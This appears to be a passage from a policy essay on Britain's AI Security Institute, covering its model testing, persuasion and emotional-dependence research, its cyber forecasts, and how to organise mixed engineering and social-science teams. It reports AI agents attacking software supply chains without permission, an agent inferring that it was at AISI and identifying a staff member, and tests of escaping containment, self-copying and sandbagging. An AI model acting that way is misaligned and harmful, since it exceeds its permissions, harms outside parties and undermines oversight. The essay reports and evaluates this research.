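By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. The teams credited in its publications include ones for chemistry and biology, red teaming, and control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do. The main team on social effects is called Human Influence. AISI has also funded social research elsewhere, with grants of up to £200,000 for studying how AI affects whole systems such as public services. It chose 20 projects in April 2025.

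Companies let AISI use their models voluntarily, sometimes before release and sometimes with weaker safeguards than the public version. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, its testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they had tried. Safeguards were improving, though. Between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers about biological weapons rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

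But AISI often cannot retrain a model to see what it would do if misused, so it may underestimate the danger. The report also left out the names of the models and companies, so customers could learn from it that some systems were much easier to abuse than others, but not which ones.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that until then AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It has since become more willing to criticise a named product. In September 2026 it announced that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI depends on OpenAI for access, so publishing this result is some evidence that OpenAI has not captured AISI.

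The AI Security Institute (AISI) is close to ministers. In September 2026 Jade Leung, who had been its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On November 29 AISI wrote directly to the prime minister, and the government published its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. The old American Office rarely had such access to people who could act. But the Office had a board from both parties and AISI doesn't, so an opposition politician has less reason to trust AISI's findings.

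#### The persuasion study

AISI's best work combining technical and social expertise is a study of political persuasion published in Science in December 2025. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with AI about politics. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how far each model moved people's opinions compared with a control group.

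It was difficult to find out what makes a model persuasive because companies keep their training methods secret. A social scientist who tested only commercial chatbots could learn that one persuades better than another, but not why. The researchers took open models of different sizes and gave them all the same basic training to isolate the effect of size. They then trained some models specifically to persuade. One method taught a model to copy persuasive conversations. Another used a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and that reply was sent.

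Larger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions mattered more. Training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. With persuasion training, a small open model could rival a much larger commercial one. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The models apparently persuaded people by making many specific claims, some of them false.

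This result required both engineers to build the models and social scientists to design an experiment that measured opinions fairly. It also means that a government that watches only the largest models will miss a campaign that trains a small one to persuade.

But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and a real campaign would first have to get people to listen. Another AISI study suggests that ordinary use is less worrying. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32 percent of chatbot users, or about 13 percent of eligible voters, had asked AI about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. The two results are compatible because most chatbots aren't set up to change anyone's vote. AISI notes that other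 studies have found larger effects on belief in misinformation.

#### Emotional dependence

AISI has also studied the attachment to AI that OpenAI warned about in 2024. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 percent did so every day. AISI then looked at a Reddit forum for users of the companion app Character.AI. During one service outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their usual rate, and many people described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep.

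Studying an outage is clever because it takes the chatbot away from everyone at once, whether or not they wanted a break. But people who post during an outage are probably the most attached, so the forum can't show how common these reactions are. The study used public posts and surveys, not the company's own records, which would have shown how many people simply did something else that evening.

### Scoring its statements on cyberattacks

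AISI has published enough about hacking to allow a first assessment of what it foresaw. Its publications can be compared with the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, 2026.

| Statement | Published | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: the length of hacking tasks AI can do doubles about every eight months | December 2025 | Too slow |
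| AISI: AI hacking may bring tangible risks "in the coming months" | May 2026 | Right on direction and timing |
| NCSC: AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | January 2024 | Hard to settle, and the reported rise came too late |
| NCSC: AI will almost certainly make attacks more frequent and intense by 2027 | May 2025 | Supported so far |
| NCSC: a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents | November 2026 | Too recent |
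| NCSC: AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years | November 2026 | Too recent |

#### The doubling trend

AISI gives AI models hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. In early 2023, the best models could complete tasks of less than ten minutes about half the time. By mid-2025, they could complete tasks of more than an hour, and AISI estimated that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

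In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the old rate and 5.9-fold at the new one. Two models AISI tested soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat even the faster trend.

Part of the revision may come from the choice of dates, because the new estimate starts in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. The test behind the estimates also includes only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how good the best models are.

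AISI had written that its December report "should not be read as a forecast", so the eight-month figure is not a failed prediction. It had also called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time might be shorter. Still, a security manager who used the figure to plan for 2026 would have underprepared. Extending the past trend would have been more accurate than the old Office of Technology Assessment's forecasts for mail and milk, but it would have failed here because the trend got steeper.

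The December report also said that models still struggled with realistic attacks that require many steps in a row. That was accurate at the time, but five months later a new version of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. AISI deserves credit for publishing the correction itself, along with the reasons to doubt the new number.

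#### The warning of May 2026

In the same May post, AISI also warned that British organisations would have to deal with the risks in the coming months, and said that the time to invest in basic security was "now". This counts as a forecast because AISI was urging action.

The rise that the NCSC reported began about four months later. The warning was therefore right about the direction and good on timing, though "the coming months" could cover a wide range of dates. Nobody can judge whether it was right about the size, because AISI gave no figure for the expected rise and the NCSC gave none for the actual one.

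The attackers' methods were less expected. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining ready-made hacking tools, designed for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten password key. The tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

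AISI's headline results came from tests in which the most advanced closed models attacked small networks with no active defences. Those results show what AI can do at its best, but the autumn's attacks depended more on what attackers could get cheaply and on how many organisations had neglected basic security. AISI's work in July 2026 was more relevant to those attacks, because it measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If so, by September attackers could freely download models about as good at hacking as the best closed ones from early in the year.

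The warning was also not very original. In January 2024 the NCSC had forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, which on its probability scale means a chance of about 95 percent or more. The rise it reported in November 2026 began eight months after that period ended, so it can't confirm the forecast. The NCSC made a similar forecast in May 2025 for the period to 2027, which looks accurate so far. These forecasts are easier to score than AISI's trends because they include a date and a probability. They would be better still if they gave a number of attacks, since almost any increase counts as "more frequent". The NCSC also judges its own forecasts when it reports the outcome, so independent figures would help.

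#### What is too recent to score

On November 3, 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. On November 24, the NCSC reported a rise since September. Perhaps the first statement was about newly discovered flaws and the second about old ones. A scorer shouldn't count the November 24 report as proof of Horne's warning, because the rise had started before he spoke.

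NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecast that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, a period that ends in November 2028. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* also makes projections to 2028.

#### The institute's own accident

AISI disclosed that during one of its routine hacking tests in 2026, AI agents "took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attacked a software supply chain without permission.

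The institute's own work had given it some warning of the accident. In March it had published a test of whether agents can break out of the closed environments meant to contain them. In April it reported that an agent inside such an environment had worked out that it was at AISI and inferred a staff member's identity. Its December report had warned in general terms that models might behave in unintended ways, but it focused on whether they would copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests, and the accident was neither of these. On October 1, AISI announced changes to its security. A body that tests dangerous abilities evidently needs people who examine its own procedures as carefully as they examine the models.

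### The dispute over scope

In 2024, critics were already complaining that the first institutes specialised too narrowly. Araujo and colleagues record worries that the institutes would neglect fairness and bias, and the opposite worry that they would neglect innovation and national competitiveness. They also give the main argument for specialising, which is that AI will affect every part of the economy, and the agencies that already oversee medicine, banking or employment know those fields better than a new institute could. But the most advanced models change so quickly that someone in government has to work full-time on keeping up with them.

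Supporters of a narrow mandate can also argue that it protects the institutes' access to unreleased models. Companies grant this access voluntarily, and they may be more willing to let a government test for bomb-making instructions than look for evidence that their product makes teenagers unhappy. Evidence of this kind of harm has cost Meta a great deal in court.

Security work also has broader political support, because legislators of both parties want to stop terrorists but disagree about what counts as bias. Ted Stevens supported the old Office of Technology Assessment but complained when it strayed into social policy. The American institute survived a change of government in 2025 with a narrower mandate, and it might well not have survived with its old one. The British institute began under a Conservative government, and Labour kept it. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious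 plan for AI* (2026) announced a package in October that promised to spread AI, help British AI firms grow and keep the country safe from threats. An institute that talks about security fits such a plan more easily than one that asks whether the spread of AI is good for people.

A narrow mandate, however, can miss harms that no test of a model will reveal. The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, for example, concern relationships that developed over months. No existing agency is clearly responsible for such harms, so if AI safety institutes leave them to specialist regulators, nobody may address them. Regulators of medicine or employment also usually can't see a model before its release, while AI safety institutes sometimes can.

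The British experience weakens the argument about access. Since December 2025, AISI has published work on persuasion, emotional dependence and flattery while deepening its partnership with Google DeepMind, forming a new one with Microsoft, and continuing to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its social research has not obviously reduced its access, but this is partly because these studies have relied on surveys, experiments and public data, none of which needs a company's consent. A proper test of the argument would be for AISI to ask companies for records of how people use chatbots over months, which it would need to study dependence well.

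As a compromise, AISI's trends report covers only social effects that are closely tied to what models can do, and leaves out what it calls "more diffuse" effects on the economy or the environment. This is sensible because it keeps the institute to questions on which its technical staff give it an advantage. But it doesn't explain the exclusion of bias, which is a property of the model that testers can measure directly, as Singapore's did, and the best defence of that exclusion is political.

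The autumn's cyberattacks are perhaps the strongest reason to doubt that a security mandate can be purely technical. To foresee them, an institute had to know how well models could hack, what criminals would pay, how quickly tools spread, and why so many organisations leave old weaknesses unfixed. The last three questions are for economists, criminologists and people who have run an IT department. The trends AISI published in December and May covered only hacking ability, and in May it acknowledged that its evidence could not show how this ability would work against defended, real-world systems.

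Some critics think an institute's powers matter more than its scope. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes an institute that keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress but treads "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament let AISI block a release, as the embryo authority can refuse a licence, it would no longer need companies' goodwill to see their models. But it would lose some of their candour, because engineers may not tell a regulator about problems they would mention to a research partner. The EU relies on legal powers, but the Commission has had them only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it learns more this way than Britain does through voluntary access.

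## Setting up a mixed team in an AI safety institute

AISI's persuasion study shows that a government institute can combine engineers and social scientists well on one project. To do so routinely, it has to make eight decisions, roughly in the order below, because the early ones limit the later ones. For example, a team that takes requests only from ministers will find it hard to publish anything that embarrasses them. Nobody has run two similar teams under different rules, so the evidence on these decisions comes from older institutions and a few studies of AI researchers.

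### Who may ask for a study

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's science department, so ministers are the obvious people to request its studies, and they are likely to use what they request. But relying on a few people for requests is risky, as the Office of Technology Assessment learned when the committee chairs who requested its studies lost their posts. The Dutch Rathenau Institute avoids that risk by choosing its own subjects, but it can produce answers that no politician was waiting for.

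The institute could reasonably take requests from ministers, regulators and parliamentary committees, and reserve perhaps a quarter of staff time for subjects the team picks itself. That share is a guess, but without a fixed one, urgent requests will take all the time. The reserved time matters most for slow harms, such as dependence on chatbots, which ministers may not ask about until they are in the news. The institute should also publish every request, including those it turns down. If most requests come from one office, or nearly all concern recent news, it needs to take requests from more offices or reserve more time.

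### Which fields share a team and a manager

The institute could set up a separate unit for social research, pay universities to do it, or put engineers and social scientists in one team. A separate unit is easier to recruit for and keeps social scientists from becoming the engineers' assistants, but the two groups can easily end up writing unconnected chapters. Paying universities seems to have a similar drawback, judging by the genome project's ethics programme.

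Collaboration is unlikely to happen by itself. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Technical researchers worked with other fields less often than social or governance researchers did. They also saw less advantage in studying people than social researchers did, although every group wanted to do more such research than it was doing. The survey recruited mainly through a multidisciplinary conference, so engineers elsewhere may be even less interested.

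*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) found that mixed teams were more likely than others to address social questions, though teams of only computer scientists now produce most of the research on those questions. The finding is about which subjects teams choose and doesn't show that mixed teams do better work.

The safest choice is a mixed team whose manager is responsible for delivering a single conclusion. A team studying dependence on chatbots might need two machine learning engineers, an experimental psychologist, a survey statistician, and someone who has worked with vulnerable teenagers. A lawyer and a security specialist could help part-time. The British AI Safety Institute has also looked for people with both technical and social expertise, as in its job advertisement *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research*. Such people are good at explaining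 each field to specialists in the other, but they are scarce, and they still need colleagues who can check their work in each field.

An institute's measure of progress will affect whom it hires. In its first months, the AI Safety Institute mainly measured its progress by its staff's combined years of experience with advanced AI, which rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. Its first major project was a "sociotechnical evaluation", one that covers people as well as technology, but the total excluded experience in studying people. Oduro and Kneese (2024), in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, urged governments to use experts from the social sciences and humanities. Participants at the Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) gave the American institute similar advice.

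Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add human participants only to make a study look valid. A manager can check for this by asking whether a draft's conclusion would change without the social scientists' work.

#### Testing the model, its users and society

A mixed team also needs a shared way to plan its work. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing at three levels. For misinformation, the team would test how often a model makes false statements, whether people believe those statements when they use a real product, and whether the product's spread affects something larger, such as trust in the news. The three kinds of work can run at the same time.

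Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the available tests in October 2023 and found few at the second and third levels. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), a guide for grant applicants, cites their work and asks for projects that examine more than the model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried something similar. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them with fixed questions, with people trying to make them fail, and with people using them normally. NIST (2025) gives these example scores, on which 10 is the highest risk:

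| Application | Fixed questions | Red teaming | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The television guide scored worst when people used it normally, while the meal planner scored worst on the fixed questions. Part of the difference is due to the last two columns including the testers' own opinions. But when only trained reviewers' ratings counted, the fixed questions still gave the meal planner its worst score and the other two applications their best. The fixed questions for the meal planner were also few and rather awkward, including a request for hamburgers, "the more raw, the better". A team that ran only one kind of test could have drawn the wrong conclusion about any of the three applications.

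Testing normal use still covers only individual users. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for long studies at many sites to find effects that build up over time. It cites a workplace study in which people using AI took on a wider range of tasks and found their work more intense and fragmented. Grading a chatbot's answers would not reveal these changes. *CIRCLE* (2026), from the same research forum, sets out a six-stage process that combines field tests, red teaming and long studies. These plans are sensible, but there is little evidence yet that they help anyone foresee harm. A new team could start with the manual NIST published in September 2026 for planning evaluations like its pilot.

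### Who controls the text

The institute's staff, rather than a minister or a panel of outsiders, should decide the final content of a report, as staff did at the Office of Technology Assessment. The institute should also publish a memo, like the one the Office sent its board, explaining which criticisms the team rejected and why.

A company that has provided an unreleased model can fairly ask to see the draft report. It should get perhaps two weeks to point out errors and trade secrets in writing, but no say over the conclusions. The same rule should apply to the institute's own ministry. The institute and the company need to agree on these terms before testing begins, since the company will be less willing to accept them once the team has found something bad.

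The team should keep dated drafts. If conclusions often become milder just before publication and nobody can point to new evidence, somebody other than the authors is controlling the text.

### How affected people and dissenters take part

The institute can survey the people a technology affects, ask them to comment, convene a citizens' panel, or hire them as researchers. These people help most when they are involved early enough to influence what the team looks for. Data & Society (2024) describes how a group of University of Washington researchers tracked its members' use of generative AI for several months to see how accessible it was, and found subtle prejudice against disabled people in some results. In Singapore, experts from several countries named the biases that mattered in their own country before anyone tested the models.

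A group of ten people can show that a problem exists, and the team can then run a survey to find out how common it is. Engineers may object that such groups are too small, but one social researcher told Bo and colleagues that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if you ask careful questions. If the team consults the group only after writing its conclusions, it is probably doing so for appearances.

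The team also needs a way to record disagreement, because the dissenters may be right, like the two geneticists who objected to Jesse Gelsinger's trial. An institute could let any team member or reviewer add a signed page of dissent to a report, with their own estimate of how likely the predicted harm is. Politicians will sometimes quote whichever opinion suits them, but leaving out a serious disagreement misleads every reader. If a team works on contested subjects for a year and nobody dissents, the director should ask whether people feel free to disagree.

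### How fast answers come

An institute can offer both long studies, like the old Office's, and two-week answers, like those in the 2026 congressional bill. A two-week note would explain what researchers already know, how sure they are, and what evidence would change the answer. A long study would then collect new evidence, and the team could update the note as results came in.

Engineers can often run a new test of a model within two weeks, but social scientists can rarely recruit and study people that quickly. Bo and colleagues asked about barriers to research with people, and lack of time scored highest, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by money at 2.3 and finding participants at 1.8. Without some preparation, the quick notes would therefore be mostly technical.

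The institute can reduce this problem by setting up an ethics committee and a pool of willing participants before the first study. A two-week note could then include a small survey. The institute should also protect the time of people working on long studies, for instance by having staff take turns writing notes. Otherwise the notes will keep delaying the studies, and after a few years the institute will have only old evidence to summarise.

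### What the team may publish

The British institute has named the product it tested in some of its results but not in others. A good default is to publish the method, the result and the product's name, and to withhold only details that would help an attacker or reveal a real trade secret. Each withheld finding should have a set date for reconsidering whether to publish it. Staff also need written rules on what they may tell outsiders, since OpenAI and the researchers it fired still disagree about whether its rules were clear.

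Customers can't rely on companies to publish this information. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers had released with their models. It scored each from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and energy use. The developers averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. This probably exaggerates the gap, because a developer scored zero for every subject it skipped, while the researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for those subjects. But developers' reporting on bias and the environment declined over time. An employee of one developer said that companies don't want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything".

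Outsiders could not always fill in the missing information, because only developers know some of it, such as how they treat the workers who label their data. An institute with access to a company can ask it for this information.

A parliamentary committee should have confidential access to the list of withheld findings. If most of them would embarrass a company or a minister but would not help an attacker, the institute is withholding findings it should publish.

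### Who must reply to a warning

American transport law has a good model for this. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it does not run the agencies that would have to make them. When the board sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the U.S. Code requires a written reply within 90 days saying whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it, or none. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department accepts and reasons for anything it rejects, and the board must publish the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. Each year the Secretary reports to Congress on the airline recommendations that the department has refused or not yet carried out.

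In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 procedures for these replies. Its agencies must now answer urgent recommendations within 30 days, meet the board's representatives at least every three months, and report serious disagreements to the department's leaders. The new procedures refer to "barriers" to adopting a recommendation where the law refers to refusing it, which could make a refusal harder to recognise. But the board classifies the replies, and *Aviation Recommendations*, a page from the hazardous-cargo agency PHMSA, lists "Open Unacceptable Response" among the possible labels.

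A department with a legal duty to reply could still refuse every recommendation, but it couldn't ignore one without breaking the law. The replies would also leave a record of who decided what, which historians of the Office of Technology Assessment would have found very useful.

Britain's AI institute, AISI, got a much faster answer when its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the directors thought AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and said he wanted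 the G-20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted the agreement's core principle to be that humans always keep control.

No other institution described here got a head of government to respond so quickly. But the response depended on his interest in the subject, and a later prime minister could ignore the next letter. A standing rule would also require the government to answer each point, including the one about safety methods, with a plan or a reason for not having one.

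For AI, 90 days is too long, because the length of hacking tasks that models can do has been doubling in less than five months. Thirty days for most warnings and one week for urgent ones would be more useful. Each warning should go to a named minister or regulator, and the institute should publish its opinion of the reply. Companies could promise in their access agreements to reply in a similar way. If officials start answering every warning with the same paragraph, either they have stopped taking the warnings seriously or the institute is sending too many.

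### What protects the budget

In October 2026 the British government promised its AI institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The sum is generous, but a later budget could take it away, as happened to the Danish Board of Technology. Establishing the institute in law, as Britain did with its embryo authority, would make it harder to close. Funding for several years at a time also helps, as does a wide range of customers who would complain about a cut.

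The institute also needs to protect social research from cuts. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. Another had designed a neuroscience study of how people use AI that would have cost about $300,000, and had to drop it after losing a grant. These figures come from only two people, but a manager who judges research by the number of papers would have reason to cut the studies of people first.

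A fixed minimum share, like the one for the genome project's ethics research, would prevent this. The director should base the share on the cost of the planned studies. If social science posts stay empty while technical ones fill quickly, that is an early sign that the institute is not meeting the minimum in practice.

### Keeping a forecast register

Somebody will eventually ask what the team's funding has achieved. The team can answer in part with a forecast register, which is a dated list of predictions, each with a probability and the evidence that will settle it. Nobody may edit an entry, but anyone who changes their mind can add a new one.

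Suppose a team made the four forecasts below in January 2027, and only the first came true by the end of that year. The forecasts and outcomes are invented.

| Forecast for December 31, 2027 | What settles it | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 percent of British adults use AI every day for emotional support or social interaction | A repeat of the institute's survey | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
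| An open model is as good at hacking as the best closed model of July 2027 | The institute's tests | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| A large AI company gives the institute six months of records on chatbot use | A signed agreement | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
| A British regulator orders a companion chatbot off the market | Published orders | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Count an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Subtract the outcome from the probability, square the result, and take the mean over all the forecasts:

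Brier score = mean of (probability − outcome)²

The four errors in the table add up to 0.50, so the score is 0.125. A perfect score is 0, and somebody who always said 0.5 would get 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected result on this score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can change only the first term, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. A team that thinks a harm has a 60 percent chance should therefore expect a worse score if it calls the harm certain, even if doing so would get more attention.

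The score means little without a comparison. Suppose the team had agreed in January on a reference rate of 25 percent, because about a quarter of similar events had happened before. Forecasting 25 percent for every event would have scored 0.1875, so the team's error was one third lower. The team has to fix the rate beforehand, because it could otherwise pick one that is easy to beat. Against a rate of 50 percent, the same forecasts would seem to have halved the error.

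#### Why four forecasts prove little

If the first event had not happened either, the team would have scored 0.275 and the reference rate 0.0625, so the team's error would have been more than four times that of the reference rate instead of one third lower. An event with a probability of 0.8 does not happen one time in five, so even a team whose probabilities were exactly right could easily have had this result.

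If the four events were independent, the outcomes in the table had about a 20 percent chance of occurring under the team's probabilities, and about an 11 percent chance if each event had a probability of 25 percent. This is weak evidence for the team, because it favours the team's probabilities by less than two to one. By a rough calculation, a well-calibrated team would need about 50 independent forecasts like these to have a good chance of showing that it beat the reference rate through skill and not luck. Ten forecasts about the same model provide much less evidence than ten independent ones, because one surprise can decide them all.

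Picking easy questions can also improve a team's score, so outsiders should choose some of the questions. The Brier score is a poor measure of forecasts of rare disasters. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecast of 10 percent adds an error of 0.01 and one of 1 percent adds 0.0001. The difference hardly affects the average, but it would matter greatly to a government deciding how to prepare. For such risks, the team should also forecast earlier signs that it can check within a year or two, such as whether a model can switch off its own monitoring in a test.

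#### Warnings that lead to action

A warning can prevent the harm it predicts, so the team can record two probabilities of that harm, one if nobody acts and one if somebody takes a particular step. For example, it might estimate a 0.6 probability that more than a tenth of a chatbot's teenage users will spend three hours a day on it if nobody acts, and 0.2 if the company introduces a daily limit.

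If the company introduces the limit, the team scores only the second forecast and keeps the first in the register without a score. Somebody outside the team should decide whether the company has introduced the limit, before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise the team could use any small change in the product as an excuse to drop a forecast that looked wrong. The team should also publish how many forecasts it has left unscored.

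The register should also record who received the warning, when they replied and what they did. If few teenagers then spend three hours a day on the chatbot, the limit may have worked, or they may have lost interest. The company could find out by applying the limit to a random half of its teenage users for the first few months and comparing the two groups.
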